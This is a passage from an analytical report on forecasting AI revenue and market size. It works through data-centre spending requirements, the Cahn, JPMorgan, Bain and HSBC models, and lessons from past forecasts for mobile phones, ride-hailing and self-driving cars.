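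Prices may also hold up better in some parts of the market. Damodaran (2026), in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, expects AI to split into a mass market, where costs fall, and a premium market for difficult tasks and replacing highly paid people. Costs are harder to cut in the premium market, and customers whose data a product depends on will find it harder to switch. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, so at least some buyers have a lot of work to give AI at current prices.

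### The case against it

Competition is already pushing customers towards cheaper products, but it has done little visible damage to Anthropic's revenue so far. Brunicki told Nolan that Anthropic's share could come under pressure as companies adopt specialised models built on cheaper open systems. In August the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well (summarised in Willison, 2026).

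Most jobs also combine tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. Suppose AI does 30% of the work in every job for almost nothing, and people spend all their time on the remaining 70%. Output can then rise by at most 43% (1 ÷ 0.7), because every additional report or house still needs the human part. Customers would buy 1.43 times as much of the AI's work, and if they paid 5% of what people used to earn for it, revenue would be $1.3 trillion. AI could earn the $4 trillion or $18 trillion in the optimistic calculation only if it did whole jobs, or tasks that are useful by themselves. That condition matters more to the estimate than the exact share of tasks that AI can do.

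Governments may slow adoption too. Damodaran expects rules that reserve some jobs for people and, in some countries, rules that make employers keep paying the workers they replace. He points out that the AI market is largest in scenarios where many people lose highly paid jobs, which makes such rules more likely.

The final objection is that the figure, like Uber's $5.7 trillion, is too broad to be proved wrong. SpaceX gave no year for its $28.5 trillion and combined prices from 2025 with demand forecasts for 2030. Damodaran called the $22 trillion AI market in SpaceX's estimate "more hallucination than estimate". American regulators can challenge exaggerated claims in a prospectus, but Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia University, told Axios that they were very unlikely to do so in SpaceX's case.

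### What revenue by a given date would show

Revenue figures can at least show whether AI developers are being paid anything like wages.

In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of $100 billion. It argued that if this passed $300 billion within a year, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stopped improving. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects Anthropic's 2027 revenue at about $82 billion if the recent slowdown continues, and at $193 billion or more on the growth rates it measured. Revenue of $82 billion would mean almost no growth from October's run rate and would be evidence against the optimistic case. Revenue of $193 billion would meet Anthropic's 2028 projection early, but could still happen if AI sells for a few percent of a wage.

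Cape Fear Advisors cites forecasts from the research firms Gartner and IDC that the world will spend $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion on business software in 2030. Exponential View, a newsletter, put the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion in mid-2026, so it would have to grow by about 60% a year to reach $1.3 trillion by then. If businesses were spending much more than that on AI, the money would have to come from outside their software budgets, most likely from payrolls. If AI revenue stayed well below that, software spending would have been a better guide than wages.

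Damodaran calculated how much revenue the AI industry would need to justify a combined value of $5 trillion. At a 20% profit margin, it would need $5 trillion in 2036, or more than $8 trillion if the market took fifteen years to mature instead of ten. To justify the $2 trillion valuation expected when he wrote, Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue in 2036, which means growing about 31% a year from its October run rate.

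If AI did work for 5% of today's pay, $5 trillion would buy work that now pays $100 trillion, more than all the world's workers earn. Revenue of $5 trillion would therefore mean either that sellers had kept prices well above the cost of computing or that customers were buying far more work than people do now. Either would support the wage-based method. Revenue of $1 trillion would be harder to interpret, because AI could be doing a third of the world's work at 5% of the pay, or a thirtieth at half the pay. Telling these apart would require knowing what customers pay for a task and what they used to pay a person to do it.

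## Working backwards from data-centre spending to required revenue

A wage-based estimate starts from what AI might earn. The same multiplication also works in reverse, starting from what companies have spent on data centres and finding the revenue that would repay them. Dividing that revenue among the likely customers gives the price each would have to pay:

price per user = required revenue ÷ (people × penetration)

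Data-centre spending is a firmer starting figure than those used in ordinary top-down estimates, because chipmakers and their largest customers publish results every quarter. The revenue required for each dollar of spending is less certain. Calculations published since 2025 put the total required at between $650 billion and $2 trillion a year. In mid-2026, customers were spending nearly $200 billion a year on generative AI.

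### From Nvidia's sales to $1.7 trillion

David Cahn, who invests for the venture-capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known calculation of this kind in *AI’s $200B Question* (2023). He started with Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, and assumed that its sales would reach a yearly rate of $50 billion by the end of 2023. He doubled this because each dollar spent on chips brought roughly another dollar of energy costs. He then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could keep half of their revenue as a margin:

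$50 billion × 2 × 2 = $200 billion

Cahn added up the AI revenue that technology companies might earn. OpenAI had $1 billion of revenue, and Microsoft expected $10 billion from AI. He assumed $10 billion each for Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. With these assumptions, which he considered extremely generous, the total was $71 billion, more than $125 billion short of the required revenue.

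Nine months later, Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* tripled the required revenue to $600 billion, which implies Nvidia sales of $150 billion a year. Even after adding a few more companies to the list of possible earners, Cahn put the gap at $500 billion. He now said the first doubling covered buildings and backup generators as well as energy, and noted that Nvidia had reached the same ratio.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which data centres supplied $107.6 billion, or 93%. The unchanged formula gives:

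$107.6 billion × 4 quarters × 2 × 2 = $1.72 trillion

Cahn used forecasts of Nvidia's sales, so his method gives a slightly higher required revenue. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If data centres account for the same share of that revenue, the requirement is $1.9 trillion. Cahn's own updated estimates were about $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026, according to Antoine Buteau's blog.

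Cahn's second doubling assumes that AI companies spend half their revenue on computing. This has been about right where it can be tested, since Anthropic spent roughly that share of its second-quarter revenue.

### What the formula leaves out

Cahn's $200 billion was the revenue that chips bought in one year must earn over their lifetime. It equals the revenue needed each year only if companies buy the same amount every year. They have bought far more each year, so most of the chips now in use are new and have had little time to earn anything.

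A rough correction is to add up the revenue required for each year's chips. Nvidia had data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion in the autumn quarter of 2025, which implies required revenue of $820 billion for that year's chips. Together with Cahn's two figures and the $1.72 trillion for 2026, the total is about $3.3 trillion. If that revenue is spread evenly over the chips' lifetimes, AI has to bring in about $670 billion in the current year if chips last five years, or about $1 trillion if they last only three. Both figures are somewhat too high, because Nvidia's year-end rate of sales is above its average for the year. But if Nvidia's sales stopped growing today, the yearly requirement would still climb towards $1.7 trillion as new chips replaced the old ones.

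Cahn expected the chips to have short useful lives. The chip Nvidia announced in 2024 was expected to deliver 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, which would halve the cost of a given amount of computing. Unless computing is scarce, the owner of an older chip has to cut its rental price by about half to compete. Rental prices did fall by more than half between early 2023 and late 2025.

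Two other omissions make the requirement too low. Cahn allowed no profit for the cloud companies that own the chips and rent them out. If they kept 30% of their rental income as profit, the $1.72 trillion requirement would rise to $2.46 trillion. He also counted only Nvidia's chips, although Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. Meta rents out little computing and uses its data centres mainly for its own products, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. If better advertising raises its sales, nobody records the increase as AI revenue. Savings aren't recorded either. A retailer that spends $1 million on an AI system and cuts its costs by $3 million has earned a good return, but only the $1 million is recorded as AI revenue. Cahn's second doubling assumes the retailer must earn $2 million of revenue from the system, and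 the savings should count towards that.

### What the largest buyers have spent

Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a total of more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is a yearly rate of $840 billion. Cahn's first doubling gives $861 billion for all the data centres that house Nvidia's chips. The two totals are close partly by chance, since Nvidia has many other customers and Amazon's figure includes warehouses.

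The companies have raised their plans for 2026 since January:

| | Planned for 2026, as of January | Planned for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald's percentages imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If spending has grown as fast over the whole of 2026 as in the third quarter, the 2025 total was about $400 billion. In 2024 Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), expected the AI build-out to cost over $1 trillion in the next several years and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. On these figures, the four companies will have spent more than $1 trillion in 2025 and 2026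 alone, although not all of it on AI.

Forecasters underestimated the spending too. JPMorgan expected the technology giants to spend more than $500 billion in 2026 (Duprey, 2025, *JPMorgan Says This Is Where You Should Be Investing in AI*). The bank's asset-management arm forecast $533 billion in January, and its researchers forecast $650 billion in June. The forecasts may cover different companies, but each was well below the $720 billion that four companies now plan to spend.

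Growth in spending may be slowing a little. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans leave $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about what they spent in the third. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn had predicted a year of data-centre delays and faster adoption by users.

### A monthly charge for every iPhone user

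In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts estimated that the AI build-out would need $650 billion in revenue a year to give investors a 10% return. They put its cost at $5 trillion or more over five years, according to InvestmentNews' *AI's $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). The required revenue equals $34.72 a month from every iPhone user or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber, according to OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. J.P. Morgan Asset Management rounds the iPhone figure to $35. These amounts imply about 1.56 billion iPhone users and 300 million Netflix subscribers.

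JPMorgan chose iPhone users as a familiar population to make the sum easier to picture. The calculation assumes that every one of them pays, but JPMorgan was not forecasting that they would.

The $650 billion looks low for a 10% return. Ten per cent of $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for electricity, staff and new chips. If half of the $5 trillion went on chips that last five years, replacing them would cost $500 billion a year, and the required revenue would be over $1 trillion. JPMorgan's figure is therefore enough only if the equipment lasts much longer, or if the $650 billion is what remains after those costs. In June 2026 the bank raised its estimate of total spending from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Raising the revenue in proportion gives about $700 billion, or $37 a month.

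The consultancy Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) gives a much larger figure. It expected the world to need 200 gigawatts of additional AI computing by 2030. Mitchell (2025), in *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend*, explains that $500 billion a year of data-centre investment equates to $2 trillion of new cloud revenue, so Bain assumed that investment would be a quarter of revenue. Bain published no assumption about how many people would pay or how much. Instead it counted money that could be redirected to AI, from American companies' spending on their own computer rooms and from the savings made by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. The total was $800 billion short of the $2 trillion.

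Bain's spending figure has proved too low. The four largest buyers spent more than $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their full-year total will probably exceed that amount even excluding Amazon's spending on warehouses, four years ahead of Bain's date. At Bain's ratio, $730 billion of investment would require $2.9 trillion of revenue.

The table divides the three requirements among groups of possible customers, assuming that everyone in the group pays. The price is per month.

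| Required revenue a year | 1.56 billion iPhone users | 450 million paid Office subscriptions | 50 million ChatGPT subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $650 billion (JPMorgan) | $35 | $120 | $1,080 |
| $1.72 trillion (Cahn's formula, 2026) | $92 | $319 | $2,870 |
| $2 trillion (Bain) | $107 | $370 | $3,330 |

Large companies spend about $1,000 to $3,500 a year on software for each employee, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. If AI cost $319 a month for each Office subscriber, employers would pay about $3,800 a year per subscriber, more than that entire budget. At $120 a month, they would pay $1,440 a year. That is conceivable for highly paid staff, but $120 is far more than the $30 a month Microsoft charges for its AI assistant, which about 3% of these subscribers have.

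Dividing the required revenue by the number of people is a poor guide when companies pay for what their programs use, as Anthropic's largest customers do. The table shows that subscriptions alone are unlikely to repay the spending, but it is much less informative about how much revenue metered use could bring in.

### HSBC's model of OpenAI

In November 2025, the bank HSBC built a more detailed model of OpenAI alone. It forecast the company's revenue from users, paying subscribers and market shares, then compared it with what OpenAI had agreed to pay for computing. According to Techzine, the model mainly assumed that users would rise from 800 million to 3 billion by 2030 and that the share who pay would rise from 5% to 10%, giving 300 million subscribers.

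HSBC's 3 billion users would be closer to 60% of adults outside China, not the 44% stated. The 44% figure matches their share of the roughly 6.8 billion people of all ages who live outside China. HSBC was therefore assuming much wider adoption than its percentage suggests.

HSBC also assumed that in 2030 OpenAI would have 56% of a $129 billion consumer market and 37% of a $386 billion business market:

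$129 billion × 56% + $386 billion × 37% ≈ $215 billion

This agrees with the total of just over $213 billion reported by Lichtenberg (2025) in *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*. The consumer part, $72 billion, equals $20 a month, today's standard price, for each of the 300 million subscribers. Some of it would come from advertising, so HSBC must have expected the average subscriber to pay less than $20 a month. Two-thirds of the total depends on businesses, and the number of ChatGPT users is a poor guide to what businesses will spend.

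In HSBC's model, OpenAI's computing costs total $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030, which leaves the company $207 billion short. Reports conflict on how HSBC calculated the shortfall. Techzine counts $282 billion of free cash flow, the money left after all costs, as a source of funds, along with $67.5 billion from investors, share sales, credit lines and cash. Subtracting both from $792 billion leaves a gap of more than $440 billion. Lichtenberg, however, reports that free cash flow would be negative. If the $282 billion is a deficit, subtracting the $67.5 billion leaves about $215 billion, close to HSBC's figure.

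The share of users who pay affects the result far more than the number of users. Raising it from 10% to 20% would add $194 billion of revenue and almost close the gap, while another 500 million users would add only $36 billion. ChatGPT's paying share was about 5.6% in February 2026, still much nearer to the starting point than to HSBC's 10%.

It's too early to say whether the revenue forecast was right. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 57% a year to rise from about $35 billion in 2026 to $213 billion in 2030. OpenAI itself forecasts over $280 billion for that year.

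### How the gap has moved since 2023

The gap between spending and revenue has grown by some measures and shrunk by others. The table applies Cahn's formula at four dates and compares the results with the annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic each report.

| | Nvidia's data-centre sales, yearly rate | Required revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic | Required ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion | about $1.7 billion | 118 |
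| Mid-2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion | about $4 billion | 150 |
| Late 2025 | $205 billion | $820 billion | $29 billion | 28 |
| Autumn 2026 | $430 billion | $1.72 trillion | $131 billion | 13 |

The gap between required revenue and the two companies' revenue has widened eightfold, from about $200 billion to $1.6 trillion. The ratio of required revenue to their revenue rose from 118 to 150, then fell to 13, because their revenue has grown more than thirtyfold since mid-2024 while the requirement has roughly tripled. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full would lower the latest ratio to 11. Other companies also sell AI, so the true ratio is lower at every date. Adjusting for chips that last five years would lower the latest ratio to about 5.

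The widening gap is a concern because investors have to recover a dollar amount, but the ratio is a better guide to whether revenue is catching up. For the ratio to keep falling, AI revenue has to grow faster than Nvidia's sales, which rose by 21% from the $89.0 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the previous quarter. Both AI developers' revenue grew faster than Nvidia's sales in the third quarter, but OpenAI's has since stopped growing, so it is now adding to the gap.

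In mid-2026, less than three years after Cahn asked his question, the total market reached nearly $200 billion a year, about what he had said the chips of 2023 needed to earn over their lifetimes. He had expected large established companies to earn most of that revenue. His list of likely earners did not include Anthropic, whose annualised revenue is now more than he had assumed for the whole list.

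### The case that the spending is sound

JPMorgan, the source of the $650 billion figure, is also among the leading defenders of the spending. In its midyear outlook for 2026, it argued that the largest buyers remain profitable and can afford their data centres, according to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026). It expected their operating cash flow to exceed $900 billion by 2027. These companies already had large businesses in advertising, software and retail before the boom, unlike the newcomers that bought 3G licences before they had any customers. Their cloud businesses are also growing strongly, as *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported in October.

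But in the same outlook, their capital expenditure exceeds $1.1 trillion in 2027. If cash flow is only slightly above $900 billion, they would have to borrow or sell shares to cover the difference, even if they returned nothing to shareholders. Being able to pay for a data centre also doesn't show that it will earn back its cost.

A second argument is that demand is strong. JPMorgan found in late 2025 that only 1–2% of data-centre space was vacant, that customers had leased 75–100% of new capacity in advance, and that the most advanced chips were sold out for 12 to 18 months. In June 2024 Cahn had written that the chip shortage was over, though he expected another when Nvidia's next chip arrived. Full data centres are good evidence that their owners will collect rent for a while, but weaker evidence of final demand, because many tenants are AI developers that pay the rent with investors'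 money. HSBC estimated that OpenAI had contracted for 36 gigawatts and that its revenue would not cover the cost. HSBC also counted Nvidia's promised investment among OpenAI's funds, so some of the money for Nvidia's chips comes from Nvidia.

HSBC remained optimistic about AI as a whole. Its analysts argued that a small increase in economic growth, in a world economy of more than $110 trillion, could outweigh the spending. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth every year for ten years, world output would be about 1%, or more than $1 trillion a year, higher at the end. The return to data-centre owners would depend on how much of that gain they could keep. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the gains from earlier innovations.

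Supporters also compare the data centres with railways, which lost money for many early investors but carried traffic for decades. Cahn agreed that cheap computing would help start-ups, and expected investors to suffer most of the harm. But he thought data centres were weaker investments than railways, because the owner of the only track between two cities can charge high prices, whereas computing sold by the hour is much the same from any supplier. Chips also lose their value far sooner than track.

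Companies rely heavily on debt to build data centres, which makes a delay in revenue more dangerous. JPMorgan expects debt to supply $4.1 trillion of the $5.5 trillion in spending through 2030, with loans covering more than 85% of the cost of an average project. Its strategists' greatest fear in 2025 was a repeat of the telecommunications boom around 2000, when companies built too much capacity and many defaulted. If AI revenue reached the required level five years late, owners would already have had to replace chips with a five-year life, and their loans would have come due.

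## Which errors recur across the cases

Eight of the main estimates for mobile phones, ride-hailing, self-driving cars and AI can already be checked against what happened. Five were too low and three were too high. The table gives the assumptions behind each estimate where the forecasters stated them or where they can be worked out from the figures. In the last column, a number above 1 means the estimate was too high. The table leaves out the data-centre calculations because they show how much revenue the owners need, and nobody offered them as forecasts.

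| Estimate | Users or spending pool | Price | Assumed share | Outcome or present state | Estimate ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, early 1980s: cellular subscribers in 2000 | 900,000 subscribers | not known | 1 American in 310 | 109 million | 0.008 |
| UMTS Forum, 2001: $233 billion of non-voice 3G revenue in 2010 | 2.3 billion mobile subscriptions | $30 a month | 28% on 3G | about $138 billion without texts | 1.7 |
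| Damodaran, 2014: $18 billion of Uber ride bookings in 2024 | $179 billion spent on taxis | 20% commission | 10% | $83 billion | 0.22 |
| GM, 2021: $50 billion of Cruise revenue in 2030 | not given | not given | not given | GM stopped funding it in 2024 | too high |
| S&P Global, 2023: $36 billion of AI software sales in 2028 | sales of 263 companies | not given | not given | Anthropic alone passed it in 2026 | too low |
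| Aschenbrenner, 2024: $140 billion from an Office add-on | 350 million subscribers | $100 a month | one-third | $5.4 billion | 26 |
| OpenAI, 2024: $11.6 billion of its own revenue in 2025 | not published | $22 a month | not published | $13.1 billion | 0.89 |
| Anthropic, 2025: a run rate of $20–26 billion at the end of 2026 | not published | not published | not published | $81 billion in October 2026 | 0.25–0.32 |
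| Bloomberg Intelligence, 2023: $1.3 trillion for generative AI in 2032 | $10.8 trillion of technology spending | not given | 12% | forecast since raised to $2.3 trillion | undecided, too low so far |
| Intel, 2017: $7 trillion for driverless services in 2050 | not given | not given | nearly half of vehicles sold | Waymo earns at most $1.5 billion a year | undecided |
| Gurley, 2014: $250 billion of Uber bookings, no date | $450 billion to $1.35 trillion of rides | not given | 19–56% | $97 billion of rides in 2025 | undecided |
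| Uber, 2019: a TAM of $5.7 trillion | 11.9 trillion miles | 48 cents a mile | none | ride bookings are 1.7% of it | a ceiling, no date |
| SpaceX, 2026: a TAM of $28.5 trillion | mostly the world's digital economy | various | none | $3.2 billion of AI revenue in 2025 | a ceiling, no date |
| Anthropic, 2026, as reported: a market over $30 trillion | $60 trillion of wages | up to the full wage | about half, if at the full wage | run rate of $81 billion | a ceiling, no date |

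### Slow adoption

Adoption friction caused the largest errors in forecasts of self-driving cars. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis for 2020, over 200 times the 4,488 cars in Waymo's fleet six years after that target date. The share of subscribers on 3G networks was about half the forecast. Office users bought Microsoft's AI assistant at a tenth of the rate in Aschenbrenner's example, although price and competing products probably explain part of that shortfall.

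Regulation kept Uber small in countries such as Germany and Japan, but such barriers did not hold back ride-hailing as a whole, and Uber's worldwide bookings were still far above Damodaran's forecast. Generative AI has also been easy to use, but getting users to pay for it has been difficult.

The fax machine shows how long friction can delay adoption. Businesses were using only about 4,000 machines for their correspondence in 1968, when one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, extracts from a 1989 book by the marketing professor Steven Schnaars, attributes the delay to machines that were expensive and could send about ten pages a day. Sales reached nearly 300,000 in 1987, after prices fell and the machines got faster. The executive was right about the product but roughly twenty years early. *Timing Technology*, an essay, argues that people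 can often foresee a successful idea but miss its date by years, because the timing depends on bottlenecks they can't predict. Robotaxis have fit this pattern so far.

### Falling prices

Prices clearly collapsed only in the 3G case, where revenue per user was less than half the forecast. Uber's take rate was higher than Damodaran expected. Aschenbrenner's price was too high from the start, since he assumed $100 when Microsoft was already charging $30.

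In other cases a lower price created so much new use that revenue rose. Revenue per American cellular subscriber halved between 1985 and 1998, while total service revenue rose 85-fold. Schnaars thought most forecasts of growth markets were grossly optimistic, and named computing as the only industry where dazzling forecasts had consistently come true. Computer prices had fallen for decades, and each fall opened a larger market. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra found that the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts had fallen short of actual growth for 15 years running, according to strategy+business' *Why Don't We Anticipate Hockey Sticks*.

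Whether revenue grows with use depends partly on how sellers charge. 3G customers paid once for a data connection, whereas Uber's passengers pay per trip and Anthropic's largest customers pay per token.

### Substitutes and other sellers

Instant messaging was already replacing text messages in the 3G forecast's target year, but texts still earned almost 17 times as much as instant messaging in 2010, and most of the lost text revenue came later. Open-weight AI models may be at a similar stage, since they have done little visible harm to Anthropic's revenue so far.

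Sometimes the substitute is a product that customers already own. In a 1969 study for AT&T, the Institute for the Future forecast that Americans would have 3 million picture telephones by 1985, bringing in $5 billion a year. That is about $139 a month for each set, in the money of the time. Customers found an ordinary telephone good enough, and very few paid for video.

The most widespread error is misjudging which companies will earn the revenue. It mainly affects forecasts for a single company and hurts investors who backed the wrong one, while a forecast of the market's total size can still be accurate. Apple earned money from applications that mobile operators had hoped to sell, and Waymo is building the robotaxi business that GM abandoned. Local rivals took over several of Uber's markets, and Cahn's 2023 list of likely AI earners left out Anthropic.

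### Markets drawn too narrowly or too widely

AT&T, Damodaran and S&P Global each used the customers of the day as a guide to the eventual market, and all three estimates were too low. AT&T seems to have counted people who wanted a telephone in their car, Damodaran counted existing spending on taxis, and S&P Global counted the sales of companies that already had generative AI products. AT&T's estimate was too low by a factor of 120 and Damodaran's by a factor of 4.6. These errors were larger than the friction or the price error in the 3G forecast.

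Forecasters who define a market too broadly usually give no date, so their estimates are hard to prove wrong. Nanotechnology is an exception. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a market of $1 trillion by 2015. Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype*, compared this with a market of under $5 billion for graphene and carbon nanotubes. The forecast was more than 200 times larger, but the comparison is unfair because Funk counted two materials and the forecast covered a whole field. The broad definition was also a problem. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* called the data collection method "highly inflationary" and noted that another forecast for 2015 had reached $2.95 trillion. SpaceX similarly enlarged its total by treating the world's digital economy as a market for its AI.

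### Whether the errors cancel

Three of the estimates can be split into factors, each a forecast divided by an outcome:

- 3G data: 0.43 (subscriptions) × 1.9 (share on 3G) × 2.1 (revenue per user) ≈ 1.7
- Office add-on: 0.78 (subscriptions) × 10 (share paying) × 3.3 (price) ≈ 26
- Uber's revenue: 0.22 (bookings) × 0.66 (take rate) ≈ 0.14

The errors partly cancelled for 3G, compounded for Uber and mostly compounded for Office. Whether errors cancel seems to depend on their cause. A forecaster who fails to foresee cheap service will expect too few users and too much money from each, and those errors offset each other. A forecaster who is too hopeful or too gloomy about the product tends to err in the same direction on every factor. Aschenbrenner assumed both a high price and many buyers, although a high price should reduce the number of buyers.

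When an estimate multiplies several factors, errors in the same direction compound. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that two errors of 20% in the same direction produce an error of 44%. If three factors are each off by a factor of two in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, they partly offset one another, and the total is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power of √3).

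MacGregor and Armstrong also asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. For large quantities that people knew little about, multiplying parts was more accurate in five cases out of six. The typical error for the yearly number of American car accidents fell from a factor of 93 to 1.9. For small quantities, multiplying parts was less accurate in three cases out of four. The typical error for yearly Argentine immigrants to the United States rose from a factor of 4.9 to 47, because people were as unsure of each part as of the total and their errors were not independent.

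Market sizes are large and uncertain, so these results give some support to top-down estimates. But the volunteers had answered advertisements in a student newspaper and were estimating facts about the present. A telecommunications analyst in 2001 already knew roughly what mobile operators earned. Population is also the easy part of a top-down estimate, and a new product's penetration and price may be as hard to guess as the total. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research that found surprisingly few studies comparing the two approaches.

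### Which forecasts people remember

The eight settled estimates are a small, non-random sample. AT&T's cellular forecast is famous because it was absurdly low. The picture-telephone forecast, made for AT&T about a decade earlier, was absurdly high and is much less well known. Someone who knew of only one would draw the wrong conclusion about AT&T, and perhaps about forecasting in general.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same habit in arguments about whether forecasting works, where supporters list forecasts that look prescient and skeptics list failures. Profession may also affect which examples people choose. Schnaars, a critic of forecasts, collected examples of predicted markets that never appeared. A venture capitalist writing in the Sherbrooke Record asked why optimistic investors and founders "keep undershooting market size".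 Investors make most of their money from the few companies that outgrow every estimate, so they are likely to remember those companies.

Timing also skews the count of errors, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its date, as S&P Global's was when Anthropic's sales passed it two years early. A forecast that is too high usually can't be proved wrong until its date arrives, unless the company gives up as GM did. The AI forecasts settled so far therefore probably include too many underestimates, and the forecasts for 2029 to 2032 could change the balance.

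Forecasters also often stand to gain from the figures they publish. Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*, a consultant's article on industry analysts, argues that many forecasters advocate the technology and gain from meeting the demand for forecasts. The UMTS Forum and GM stood to gain from high figures, and their forecasts were too high. OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted to impress investors, but both underestimated their own revenue. A company that must soon show investors its results has a reason to forecast carefully, whereas an estimate of total addressable market with no date does not carry the same risk of being proved wrong.

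### Studies of large sets of forecasts

Researchers who score whole collections of forecasts avoid some of these problems. Schnaars reviewed dozens of studies, including work by companies, magazines and think tanks from the 1960s on, and concluded that only about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. An earlier article he wrote with Conrad Berenson found that fewer than one in four forecasts came true. The two findings are probably not independent, because Schnaars worked on both and they cover the same subject.

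Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* assessed 100 forecasts of innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. More than 55% of the innovations had not occurred by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the most carefully documented study. It covers forecasts made at least ten years ahead, drawn from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003.

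The team analysed 423 forecasts. The success rate was 37% for technology and 18% for the economy, the subject closest to market revenue. Mullins calculated that a random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. Open Philanthropy does not find that benchmark, which depends on an assumption about how long events could take, convincing. Twelve of 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book succeeded (38%), which is close to Albright's result, although the tests were different.

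Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, the same conclusion he had reached with Fye, Charbonneau and other colleagues in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Adoption can still be slower than expected in most cases, because Mullins could measure an error in years only for the 236 events that did happen. That comparison leaves out forecasts of things that never happened, which include the most overoptimistic ones.

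None of these researchers scored dollar forecasts of market size. Their results are some evidence of whether and when a technology will arrive, but very little evidence of what its sellers will earn. The team could not verify more than 40% of the usable forecasts, and the ones it could verify may have been easier to get right.

### Targets that companies show to investors

There is better evidence on companies' forecasts of their own finances. Before a company goes public, its managers present it to investors in meetings called a roadshow. Alhusaini, Blankespoor and colleagues (2025), in *Finding an Alternative Path*, collected the slides from 942 American roadshows between 2011 and 2020. In 37.6% of them the company gave numerical targets, mostly for profits and costs as a share of revenue. Like a TAM, the targets had no date, but they did not measure market size.

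The median company expected its operating profit to improve by 44 percentage points of revenue. In the latest available results, 88% of companies were more than 10 points away from their operating-profit target, and only 13% ever reached the low end of it. They did much better on gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells. Only 23% missed that target by more than 10 points, and about half exceeded it. Between 27% and 35% exceeded their revenue-growth target.

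The pattern suggests that optimism is greatest for results that a young company is still far from achieving. The company already sees the costs and prices that determine its gross profit every month, but its operating profit also depends on how cheaply it can run a much larger business. The AI developers' forecasts fit this explanation, since those for the next year were more accurate than most estimates of whole markets. The pattern does not show that market-size estimates are biased by a similar amount.

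### Past technologies as a guide

A forecaster can start from how a reference class, a group of similar earlier technologies, spread. Bass did this successfully when he based his satellite forecast on cable television. In Mullins's study, forecasts that extended past numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the difference may reflect that study's unusually difficult questions.

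Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Someone who compared generative AI with consumer gadgets would expect it to disappoint, and someone who compared it with computing would expect it to exceed forecasts. Growth rates are a less arbitrary guide. No company in Mauboussin and Callahan's sample grew by more than 40% a year for ten years. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, but that is compatible with this record, because if its sales then stayed flat, its growth over ten years would average only 25% a year. The reference class is still useful for judging forecasts for the 2030s, but it did not help predict growth in 2026.

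### Bottom-up checks

Observed sales are useful for detecting a wrong price or share. Using Microsoft's list price, for example, would have reduced Aschenbrenner's error by a factor of 3.3. Sales are much less useful for estimating how large a new market can become, as the forecasts by S&P Global and Damodaran show. The most useful early evidence on Uber came from San Francisco, where it had operated longest, because people there had already had time to change their habits.

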